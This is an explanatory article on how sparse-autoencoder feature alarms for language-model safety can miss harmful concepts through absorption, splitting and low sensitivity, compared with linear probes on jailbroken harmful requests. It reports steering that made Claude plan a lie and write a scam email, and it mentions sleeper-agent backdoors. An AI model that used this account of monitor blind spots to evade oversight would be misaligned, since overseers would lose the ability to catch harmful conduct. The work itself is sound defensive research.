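# Do safety monitors built on individual sparse features miss distributed harmful concepts?

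## Sparse features, probes and how a safety alarm is built from them

A safety monitor for a language model is a detector that runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when a text, or the model's own conduct, looks harmful. Some monitors read only the model's input and output text. Others read the numbers the model computes in between, which may reveal a request for a weapon or a plan to deceive even when the wording looks innocent. One way to build this second kind of monitor uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites those numbers as a long list of features. Researchers look for a feature that responds to a concept such as deception and set an alarm to go off when it does. This design assumes that one feature captures the whole concept. If the concept is spread over dozens of features, or if part of it has no feature at all, the monitor will miss some of the cases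 it was built to detect.

### Activations and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token. That vector, written $h$ below, is the activation. Its single entries are hard to interpret, because the same entry tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, set out the assumption behind this, which goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. A concept corresponds to a fixed direction $\phi$, and the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. On the strong version of the hypothesis, the whole activation is a sum of such directions, each with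 its own strength $\alpha_i$:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

A related assumption, the superposition hypothesis, holds that a model represents far more concepts than the vector has entries. This requires the concepts' directions to be nearly, but not exactly, at right angles, so a reading of one concept picks up a little noise from the others.

Neither hypothesis is settled. Linear detectors work for many concepts, which supports the weaker claim that some concepts are directions. But Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples, including concepts that occupy several interacting subspaces. A monitor that reads one direction would not fully capture such a concept, however well its builders chose the direction.

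### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to recover the list of directions without anyone telling it what the concepts are. It has two layers. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either silent or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each in proportion to its activity:

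$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts both layers to make the following quantity small, averaged over a great many activations:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the network to explain each activation with few features, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. The objective does not refer to deception or harm. A person or another language model labels a feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active and describing what they share.

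*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used these formulas on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Its three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The part that an SAE fails to rebuild, $h - \hat h$, is called the SAE residual, and here it held up to 35% of the variance. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, so much of its size was wasted.

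### From one feature to a nonlinear probe

A probe is a classifier that takes activations, or something computed from them, as input. Published studies compare an alarm built on a single feature with several kinds of probe.

| Detector | What it computes | Labels it needs | What a person can read off it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature alarm | Activity of one chosen feature, against a threshold | A few prompts to find the feature, harmless texts to set the threshold | The feature's label and the tokens where it fired |
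| k-sparse probe | Weighted sum of k selected features | Harmful and harmless texts, to select features and fit weights | A short list of labels with weights |
| Whole-dictionary SAE probe | Weighted sum over every feature | Harmful and harmless texts, with many more weights to fit | The labels with the largest weights, out of a very long list |
| Dense linear probe | Weighted sum of the raw activation's entries | Harmful and harmless texts | A score; the direction comes without a label |
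| Nonlinear probe | A small neural network or a polynomial on the raw activation | Harmful and harmless texts, usually more of them | Mostly just a score |

"SAE probe" refers to either of the two classifiers that take features as input, and "subspace monitor" refers to any detector that uses several directions jointly. Since a text has many tokens, each detector needs a rule for combining token scores into one decision, such as taking the highest score.

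A single-feature alarm and a dense linear probe both read one direction in the model's activations. The probe computes $w \cdot h + b$ and compares the result with a threshold. The alarm does the same with the feature's encoder, apart from a ReLU that makes no difference at any threshold of zero or above. The SAE learns its direction by training to reconstruct activations sparsely, without regard to the task, whereas the probe learns its direction from labelled examples of the harm. On any given set of tokens, the best possible dense linear probe does at least as well as the best single feature, because it can use any direction, including the feature's. The case for the feature must therefore depend on a shortage of labelled examples, better behaviour on unfamiliar data, or a feature description that a reviewer can check.

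A probe on several features can draw boundaries that no single direction can, because each feature has passed through its own ReLU before the probe takes a weighted sum. A nonlinear probe can also respond to combinations of features. Suppose a text is harmful only when it touches on both a toxic chemical and concealment. A linear probe adds the two activations, so a very strong activation for the chemical alone can produce the same score as moderate activations for both. A probe that includes the product of the two activations can distinguish these cases.

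The need for labelled data varies widely in practice. Barez and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger switches on. The experimenters took questions such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, paired each with a yes and a no answer, and subtracted the average activation for one set from that for the other. The resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, though the prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the wide gap between the two kinds of activation in those models, which many other directions would also have separated. The gap may be smaller in cases of real deception.

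### Where the hope for single features came from

Templeton and colleagues found features for secrecy, influence and manipulation, "treacherous turns", biding one's time while hiding one's strength, scam emails, and the development of biological weapons. Several also affected Claude's behaviour. When the researchers held the secrecy feature at five times its maximum activity, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. When they forced up the scam feature, it wrote a fraudulent email that it otherwise refused to write.

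SAEs were attractive for monitoring partly because they required less work for each concept. An SAE is trained once and yields millions of directions, and finding the relevant one typically took one or a few well-chosen prompts, whereas a linear probe might need its own dataset for each concept. The researchers also built probe directions from the same few prompts, but could not interpret any of them from the texts that activated them most. They compared the two methods for interpretation and steering, but did not measure which detects harm better.

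The paper describes a hope of one day knowing reliably whether a model is lying, but states that the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". It also cautions against reading much into the mere existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. For example, the texts that most activate the feature for biding time include dialogue about characters waiting for revenge, so a monitor has to distinguish a model that is hiding something from one that is reading fiction.

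Templeton and colleagues tested whether a concept is present when its feature fires. For four features with straightforward meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, strong activity was a reliable sign of the concept. They found it hard to measure rigorously whether a feature fires whenever its concept is present, and left that to later work. This further gap matters more for an alarm, which would miss cases where the concept is present but the feature doesn't fire.

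Laboratories have still used named features. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports monitoring training transcripts with features such as "strategic manipulation". It flagged transcripts where a feature's peak activity reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set and reviewed the most worrying groups by hand. The white-box analysis in Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies instead on descriptions of activations in ordinary language.

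Enthusiasm for SAEs has cooled outside this use, partly because Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent. To reconcile the good and bad results, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but still powerful for discovering unknown ones. An alarm for bioweapon requests acts on a known concept, because its builders already know what they want to catch. Searching training transcripts for odd behaviour is closer to discovering unknown concepts.

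### How to score an alarm

Two measures recur in this literature, and they can rank the same detectors in opposite orders. The first is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly drawn harmful text above a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The second is recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful texts that score above a threshold set so that only a stated share of harmless texts, say 1%, score above it.

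A detector with a higher AUROC can catch fewer harmful messages when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose two detectors score 10 harmful and 100 harmless messages. Detector A scores every harmful message above 95 of the harmless ones and below the other five, so its AUROC is 0.95. Detector B is a single feature that fires on seven of the harmful messages and is zero on everything else. Those seven score above every harmless message, and the other three harmful messages tie with all the harmless ones, so its AUROC is (700 + 150) / 1,000, or 0.85. If only one false alarm is allowed per hundred harmless messages, detector B catches seven of the ten harmful messages, while detector A catches none because five harmless messages score above all the harmful ones.

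An operator cares about the second result. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day and a hundred of them are harmful. A false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, all of which need review. Review capacity therefore limits the tolerable false-positive rate, and a detector's usefulness depends on how many harmful messages it catches at that rate. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than the operator could review. Anthropic's 99th-percentile rule sets a more manageable threshold. Each feature flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, although the total rises as more features are monitored. Anthropic then had to discard groups of flagged transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction.

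The example also shows that lowering a single-feature alarm's threshold does not help when the feature is inactive on a harmful message. If detector A's operator accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, its recall rises from 0% to 100%. Detector B's three missed messages score exactly zero, as do all the harmless ones, so any threshold low enough to catch them would flag every message.

### Three questions about a missed case

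An alarm on one feature can miss a harmful text for at least three reasons, and each needs a different fix. The activation may not contain the information that the text is harmful, the SAE may have lost that information, or the SAE may have kept it but spread it over features that the alarm does not monitor.

Probes on the raw activation address the first possibility. If a dense linear probe separates harmful from harmless texts it has not trained on, something in the activation distinguishes them. If only a nonlinear probe does, the information is there but not along one direction. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Presence may be enough for a filter on harmful requests, but it is weaker evidence that a model is deceiving someone, since the probe may have picked up the topic of the conversation or some quirk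 of the training examples.

The figures usually reported for an SAE make it hard to judge whether it preserves the information. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned the right features, though synthetic data can only suggest how far this is true of language models. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name all of them. Rare concepts, which probably include some harmful knowledge, were the least likely to have their own feature. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, they estimated that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion working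 features to include one for it.

An SAE can still keep information about a concept that has no feature of its own. In the researchers' example, New York City could lack a feature but be identifiable from two others, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York state. The fair test of what an SAE keeps is therefore to compare a probe on the original activation with a probe on the whole dictionary or on the reconstructed activation. Even then, the whole-dictionary probe could do worse because it has to fit a huge number of weights to too few examples.

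The remaining question is whether one feature carries the concept. Templeton and colleagues had a feature that fired on many kinds of programming error in several languages, but they still suspected that many other features represented other kinds of error. One can measure how widely a concept is spread by using labelled examples to find the best single feature, then the best probe on two, ten and a hundred features, and measuring how fast recall rises. If the feature is instead chosen by its label, a failed alarm is harder to interpret, because the concept may be spread out, the feature's label may be wrong, or the dictionary may contain a better feature that nobody noticed.

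## How one concept ends up in several features

To count the cases that a feature misses, researchers need a concept with a right answer for every case. The first letter of a word is a much better choice than deception, because people disagree about borderline examples of deception and nobody has a complete list of them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first letters in *A is for Absorption* to test whether features fire on everything they appear to represent. Spelling is unrelated to safety, but the fault they found follows from how SAEs are trained, so it could affect any broad concept that has narrower ones beneath it.

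### The feature that missed "short"

Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 models. The researchers prompted the model to name the first letter of a word and recorded the activation at that word's token. They trained 26 dense linear probes, one per letter, on 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. Then they searched each SAE for the feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's direction. Usually one feature, or at most a couple, stood out.

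On the test words, no SAE's features matched the probes' F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct) in a number between 0 and 1. The type of error depended on the SAE's L0, the average number of features active per token. When L0 was low, the letter features usually fired correctly but missed many words. When L0 was high, they missed fewer words but fired on many wrong ones.

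One SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, has a feature, number 6510, that looks like a detector for words beginning with S. It reaches an F1 score of 0.81 but does not activate on "short", a word that the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Someone reading its top examples would have no reason to connect it with spelling.

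Chanin and colleagues checked whether feature 1085 was supplying the missing letter information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction), about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature usually does on S-words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation. When the researchers set feature 1085 to zero, the model's preference for S over other letters dropped sharply, and no other feature had a comparable effect. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test after removing the S component from the feature's direction. The model's answer therefore depended on letter information carried by the feature for the word. They called this fault feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more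 specific feature carries its information instead.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours absorption

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$. Since "short" starts with S, its activation is $u + v$. The activation for any other S-word contains $u$ but not $v$.

The readable solution has one feature for each direction. On "short", both fire with activity 1, and the SAE rebuilds $u + v$ exactly. Now change the first feature's encoder to $u - v$ and leave its decoder direction at $u$. Let the second feature's encoder be $v$, but make its decoder direction $u + v$. On other S-words, the first feature still has activity $(u - v)\cdot u = 1$ and the second is silent, so nothing changes. On "short", the first feature's activity is

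$$(u - v)\cdot(u + v) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

while the second has activity 1 and rebuilds $u + v$ alone. Reconstruction is still perfect, but the SAE now uses one feature where it previously used two.

Training can reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues describe the degree of absorption by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with encoder $u - \delta v$ for the general feature and decoder direction $v + \delta u$ for the specific one. Reconstruction is perfect at every value of $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is, the average activity of the two features is

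$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

The penalty's slope is $-p_{11}$, so each small step towards absorption lowers the penalty as long as the specific concept sometimes occurs. The training objective for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs also multiplies activity by the length of the feature's direction. This weakens the incentive for absorption but doesn't remove it. The penalty on "short" falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1.

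A simulation produced the same result. The researchers built activations from four known directions and trained an SAE with four features on them. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one direction occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general direction stopped firing when both were present, and the two unrelated features were unaffected. Absorption also appeared in SAEs that cap the number of active features instead of penalizing activity, since it frees a slot for another feature.

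The general feature can stay weakly active when the specific concept is also present. In a variant where the general concept varied in strength, the feature's activity fell from 1.00 when that concept occurred alone to 0.22 when the two occurred together. It reached zero when the general concept's strength dropped to 0.75. A monitor could miss the general concept even when absorption is only partial, because a threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare could exclude an activity of 0.22.

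The same arithmetic would apply to a feature for dangerous requests if the SAE also had a feature for, say, one particular nerve agent. Any request for help making that agent would be dangerous, so the general feature could fail to activate on exactly those requests. This prediction follows from the mechanism, but the spelling experiments do not test it.

### How often features are absorbed or split

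To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues collected words that the linear probe classified correctly but that activated none of the features they had identified for that letter. For each word, they then looked for the feature whose removal most damaged the model's spelling. They counted the case as absorption if that feature's direction had some alignment with the probe (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect was clearly larger than any other feature's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. This probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the missing direction.

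Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Wider SAEs and those with a lower L0 had more of it. The amount also seems to depend heavily on the model. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an absorption score based on the same first-letter task and reported 0.19 for a standard SAE on Gemma 2 2B and 0.15 on Llama 3 8B, but only 0.007 on Qwen3 8B. A monitor builder therefore has to measure absorption on the model in question rather than assume a typical rate.

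Feature splitting is easier to handle. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and tokens starting with a capital "L". Adding a second feature raised a k-sparse probe's F1 score by about 0.08, and each further feature raised it by less than 0.01, which shows that the concept has two main pieces. Both have recognisable labels, so a person searching for an "L" feature would probably find both and could include them in the alarm. By contrast, someone searching for an "S" feature wouldn't think to include the one for "short", and there may be many such features for other words.

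*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) describes idealised forms of splitting and absorption. In a perfect split, the narrower features all have the original feature's direction and divide its cases among themselves, so their activities add up exactly to the original's. Each narrower feature alone can look like a poor match. If ten of them have equal shares of the original's squared activity, each has an activation similarity of only about 0.32 with it, where identical activity scores 1. In the absorption model, the general feature switches off wherever the specific concept occurs, and a single feature represents both concepts there. Adding this feature to the alarm catches the missing cases, but the feature's activity doesn't measure the general concept alone.

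### How reliably features fire on similar texts

Most concepts, unlike first letters, have no answer key to check a feature against. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that doesn't need one. For each feature, they collected 15 passages on which it fires, asked a language model to write ten new passages of the same kind, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages on which it fired.

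On Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million, so most features fire on most texts that resemble their known examples. But some features are very unreliable, and looking at their top examples doesn't reveal this. In one group, 1,347 features scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability and so would look like good candidates for an alarm. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (just under 2%) fired on a fifth or fewer.

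A low score could also mean that the language model wrote unsuitable passages. To check this, the researchers showed people 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real activating examples and unrelated texts. The raters called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's known examples, compared with 83% of the real activating examples. Most of the failures therefore seem to be cases where the feature did not activate on suitable text.

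The results may still overstate how well these features would work in a safety monitor. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to yield 15 examples in two million tokens, or that needed a longer context to fire. These filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs, which could easily include features for rare kinds of harm. Their test also measures whether a feature fires on texts like its own examples, which is easier than firing on everything its label covers. In early trials, giving the text-writing model an automatic description of the feature made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general. An operator who picks a feature because it is labelled "deception" could likewise find that the label is too general.

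### Choosing the right sparsity

Some of these faults depend on how sparse an SAE is. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE below it mixes concepts that tend to occur together. Researchers often treat L0 instead as a free choice between readability and accurate reconstruction. The paper simulated activations from 50 known directions, 11 of which were active on average, and trained an SAE on them with an L0 of 5. Its features mixed several directions, but it had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true directions and held to the same L0 (4.88). When L0 is too low, training to reduce this error therefore favors mixed features over the true directions. Every feature was affected when L0 was too low, whereas many stayed correct when it was too high.

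If two concepts rarely occur together, the feature for one can also mix in a negative amount of the other. A feature for a kind of harm might then respond less strongly when a request combines that harm with a topic that rarely accompanies it, though the simulations do not test this.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing L0 by measuring the average overlap between the features' directions. In their simulations, the overlap was smallest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way matched the one at which k-sparse probes performed best. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. The other evidence supports this conclusion, since low-L0 SAEs had more absorption in the spelling task, and Tian and colleagues found higher sensitivity at higher L0. If a feature doesn't activate, no alarm threshold can catch the miss, so it makes sense for a monitor to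 use a somewhat less sparse SAE and for reviewers to check the extra false alarms.

### Changing the design of the SAE

Absorption can arise even in an SAE with the right number of active features, so other researchers have changed the SAE's design. Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of features and require the smaller groups to rebuild the activation without the rest, which favours keeping general concepts intact. OrtSAE penalises features whose directions are too similar.

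*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) instead arranges features in a tree and allows a specific feature to fire only if the general feature above it is active. If "short" sat beneath "starts with S", then "starts with S" would have to be active whenever "short" fired. On GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, Tree SAEs had less splitting and absorption than a standard SAE and were about level with Matryoshka SAEs. Features under the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, which suggests that they cover different cases. The drawback was that a large number of features never fired.

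The tree rule guarantees that the general feature is active, but not that it is strongly active. Cao and colleagues describe a feature for time words, such as "weekdays" and "morning", that also fires weakly on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". An alarm set to respond to any activity would fire on these words too, while a higher threshold could bring back some of the misses that the tree was meant to prevent.

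Jin and colleagues' method, consistency regularisation (C²R), adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of training examples. Suppose a concept occurs with strength 1 in 100 examples. The usual activity penalty is 100 whether one feature fires on all of them or two features fire on 50 each. C²R instead takes the square root of each feature's summed squared activity. This gives 10 for the single feature and about 14.1 for the two together, so splitting the concept raises the penalty. The penalty applies to pairs of features with similar directions, to avoid merging unrelated concepts.

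| SAE design | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Absorption, Qwen3 8B | Features per letter, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Batch TopK) | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 1.10 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 | 1.06 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 | 1.04 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 1.07 |

The figures come from Jin and colleagues, who averaged results over five training runs for Gemma 2 2B. In these runs, C²R removed about two-thirds of the absorption without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs removed more but made reconstruction slightly worse. Splitting changed only slightly, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

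Redesigned SAEs have not been shown to make single-feature alarms safe. These scores concern the first letters of words, and the same reduction may not carry over to deception or weapons. Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider in all seven designs they compared, including Matryoshka. Barez and colleagues report that retraining the same SAE from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features. An operator who retrains an SAE may therefore have to find and test the alarm feature again.

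### What a probe reads and an alarm discards

A short calculation shows exactly what a dense linear probe has access to and a single-feature alarm lacks. An SAE rebuilds the activation $h$ as a constant $b$ plus a sum of feature directions. Calling the SAE residual $r$, we have

$$h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + r$$

where $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. Multiplying both sides by the probe's weights $w$ gives

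$$w\cdot h = w\cdot b + \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot r$$

The probe's score is the sum of a constant, a contribution from each active feature, and a contribution from the residual. This holds for any SAE, however badly trained, because the residual is by definition whatever the features leave out. Each feature contributes in proportion to how strongly it fires and how closely its direction aligns with the probe's. Chanin and colleagues suggest using these contributions to detect absorption with less compute, since they don't require removing features one at a time.

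An alarm on feature $j$ keeps $f_j$ and discards the rest. Losing the constant is harmless because it only shifts the threshold, but losing the other terms can matter a great deal. On "short", the main S feature contributes nothing and feature 1085 contributes about as much as the main feature normally would, so the probe's score barely changes while an alarm on the main feature stays at zero. Some of the discarded contributions are also negative. If a deception probe gives a negative weight to a direction associated with fiction, a strong fiction feature will lower its score. A single-feature alarm cannot use this evidence, which might have prevented some of the false alarms on fiction that Anthropic had to discard by hand.

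A whole-dictionary SAE probe can match the dense probe's score, apart from the constant and $w\cdot r$, by giving each feature the weight $w\cdot d_i$. The size of $w\cdot r$ depends on the concept, and Smith and colleagues found that some information about harmful intent is lost this way.

### Two illustrations of how to combine features

The right way for a monitor to combine several features depends on how the concept is spread across them, as two invented examples show. The identity does not determine which way is right.

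In the first illustration, a harmful concept has ten sub-kinds of equal size. Each has its own feature, which catches 90% of that sub-kind and fires on 0.1% of harmless texts. An alarm on one feature catches 9% of all harmful cases, and even a perfect feature for one sub-kind would catch only 10%. An alarm that sounds when any of the ten features fires catches 90%, and its false-positive rate is $1 - 0.999^{10}$, or about 1%, if the false alarms are independent.

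Adding up the ten readings can work much worse than checking each one separately. Suppose each reading has normally distributed noise and a sub-kind raises only its own feature's reading. A rise of about 4.4 standard deviations would give the stated 90% recall at 0.1% false alarms. The sum includes the noise of all ten readings, so the same rise is only 1.4 standard deviations of the sum. At 1% false alarms, the sum catches about 17% of harmful cases.

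In the second illustration, a harmful text raises each of sixteen independent features by half a standard deviation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an alarm on one feature catches about 3% of harmful texts. An alarm that sounds when any of the sixteen is high catches only about 5%, because each feature needs a stricter threshold to keep the total false-positive rate at 1%. An alarm on the sum of the sixteen readings catches about 37% at the same false-positive rate. The rises add up to $16 \times 0.5 = 8$, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only to $\sqrt{16} = 4$, so the sums for harmful texts average two standard deviations above those for other texts.

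| Invented case, about 1% false alarms unless stated | One feature | Any feature | Sum of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sub-kinds, one strong feature each | 9% (at 0.1% false alarms) | 90% | 17% |
| Sixteen weak features that all rise together | 3% | 5% | 37% |

Both gains have limits. The "any feature" rule raises many false alarms when a concept has been absorbed into many narrow features. With a hundred features at a 0.1% false alarm rate each, it would flag almost 10% of harmless texts. The gain from summing depends on the noise being independent across readings. If every pair of the sixteen readings had a correlation of just 0.1, the sum's recall would fall from 37% to about 14%.

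Unlike the normally distributed readings in these examples, most real SAE features are exactly zero on most tokens. This makes a weighted sum safer for split concepts than the 17% suggests, because the nine irrelevant features add no noise when they are zero. A dense linear probe lacks this advantage because it adds up the underlying directions with their noise still included. A probe on a handful of features could therefore outperform a dense linear probe on a concept made up of separate sub-kinds, especially if the sub-kinds share no direction.

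Labelled harmful texts can help an operator tell the cases apart. If different features fire on mostly different texts, the concept probably has separate sub-kinds, and the alarm should respond when any of the features fires. If many features rise slightly on the same texts, the monitor should add up their readings, using weights learned from examples.

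## Harmful requests to Gemma 2: one feature, a few features and a dense probe

First letters made for a clean test, but they aren't a safety concern. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a comparison on harmful intent in users' requests, which chat services do need to detect. They tried the best single feature, small sets of features and a dense linear probe on the same prompts to the same model. They then tested each detector on jailbreaks that were absent from its training data. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something it was safety-trained to refuse.

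The SAE probes did worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks, though the team had expected them to do better. A dense probe fits a weight for every entry of the activation, so it can learn any quirk that happens to distinguish the harmful training examples from the harmless ones. A probe on a few features is less able to do this. If those features represented ideas such as danger or violence, the sparse probe would have to rely on them, and they would still be present when the jailbreak changed.

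### Separating harmful intent from harmful words

Smith and colleagues labeled a prompt harmful if the user was asking for help with something harmful, whether or not the model complied, so a successful jailbreak did not change the label. For training, they took harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The OOD set took its harmful requests from AdvBench and also included Google's internal chat data and a set of toxic-sounding prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

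The researchers then made both classes harder to classify. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. The training data used three role-play prompts and one string of characters found by an optimisation program. Two other published jailbreaks appeared only in the OOD set. Where the researchers had jailbreaks of different strengths, they put the weaker ones in the training data.

Other prompts kept the harmful text but asked the model to do something harmless with it. In the training set, the user asked how many words the text contained, or put it in a numbered list and told the model to ignore that item. In the OOD set, the user asked for the text in capitals or for synonyms of its key words. A detector that responds only to dangerous words fails on these prompts, because the same words occur in both classes. The full dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples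 of the same kind and 3,850 OOD examples.

All the detectors used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where probes had worked most reliably. The researchers either max-pooled, taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, or used only the token that marks the end of the user's turn. Max-pooling generally worked slightly better. They suspect the difference was small because the model gathers information about harm at the end-of-turn token.

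The choice of SAE could have decided the result. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on general text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report, studied the refusal direction, which affects whether a model refuses a request, in the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B. SAEs trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few readable features. The relevant concepts were either missing or "shattered across many latents" (features). The remedy was to train a new SAE on chat data. Smith and colleagues likewise fine-tuned their SAEs on chat replies, and tested both the original and fine-tuned versions.

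### How the detectors scored

The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training and validation examples, and 0.999 on the OOD set. A single direction in the activations is therefore enough to tell whether a request is harmful, even for new jailbreaks.

An AUROC this high also guarantees a minimum recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts score above it, and the probe misses a share $m$ of the harmful ones. Each missed prompt scores below that 1% of harmless prompts, so at least $0.01m$ of all harmful–harmless pairs are in the wrong order. With an AUROC of 0.999, only 0.001 of the pairs can be in the wrong order, so $m$ is at most 0.1 and recall is at least 90%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which a large service may need, the same argument guarantees no minimum recall.

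The best single feature did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. A misleading label cannot explain this, because the researchers chose the feature that best separated the two classes, regardless of its description. The harmless tasks built around harmful text probably caused part of the failure. A feature for violent content would fire both on a violent request and on a request to count the words in one. To tell them apart, a detector also needs evidence about what the user wants done with the text.

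Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data considerably improved the single-feature results. In some cases, the best fine-tuned feature came close to the dense probe on the OOD set. A single feature can therefore detect harmful intent, but an operator would have to know in advance which SAE and which feature would work on unseen attacks.

Smith and colleagues tried k-sparse probes with between 2 and 50 features. They selected the features either by the difference in average activation between harmful and harmless training prompts, or with a regression that pushes most weights to zero. Both methods gave similar results. They write in their summary that it takes about 20 features to fit the training set, but report in their results section that five or more largely close the gap to the dense probe, usually with a small gap remaining. They do not explain the difference. Perhaps the first five features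 bring most of the gain and the next fifteen remove the last errors. On familiar data, a small group of features recovers most of what a single feature misses.

On the OOD set, the k-sparse probes lost more performance than the dense probe. Feature splitting could explain this. If an SAE has separate features for several styles of harmful request, a k-sparse probe may select only the ones that respond to the four jailbreaks in its training data. A new jailbreak may then activate other features that the probe does not use. A dense probe can use a direction that all the harmful requests share, even if the SAE has no feature for it. This explanation fits both the near-perfect scores on familiar prompts and the weaker scores on new jailbreaks, but the experiment did not test it.

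Fine-tuning closed about half of the gap between SAE probes and the dense probe. Training an SAE on chat data from scratch gave about the same result, as did resetting some features before fine-tuning so that they could learn new concepts. Even adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference. Smith and colleagues found this curious and thought that noise in their setup might be hiding real effects.

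### What the SAE's reconstruction loses

Smith and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the SAE's features and trained a new linear probe on them to test whether the SAE had lost information or the sparse probes had only left out the features containing it.

| Data | Dense probe on raw activations (AUROC) | Loss with the original SAE's reconstruction | Loss with the fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction |
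|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.0 | 0.00087 | 0.0013 |
| Held out, same kind | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| OOD | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

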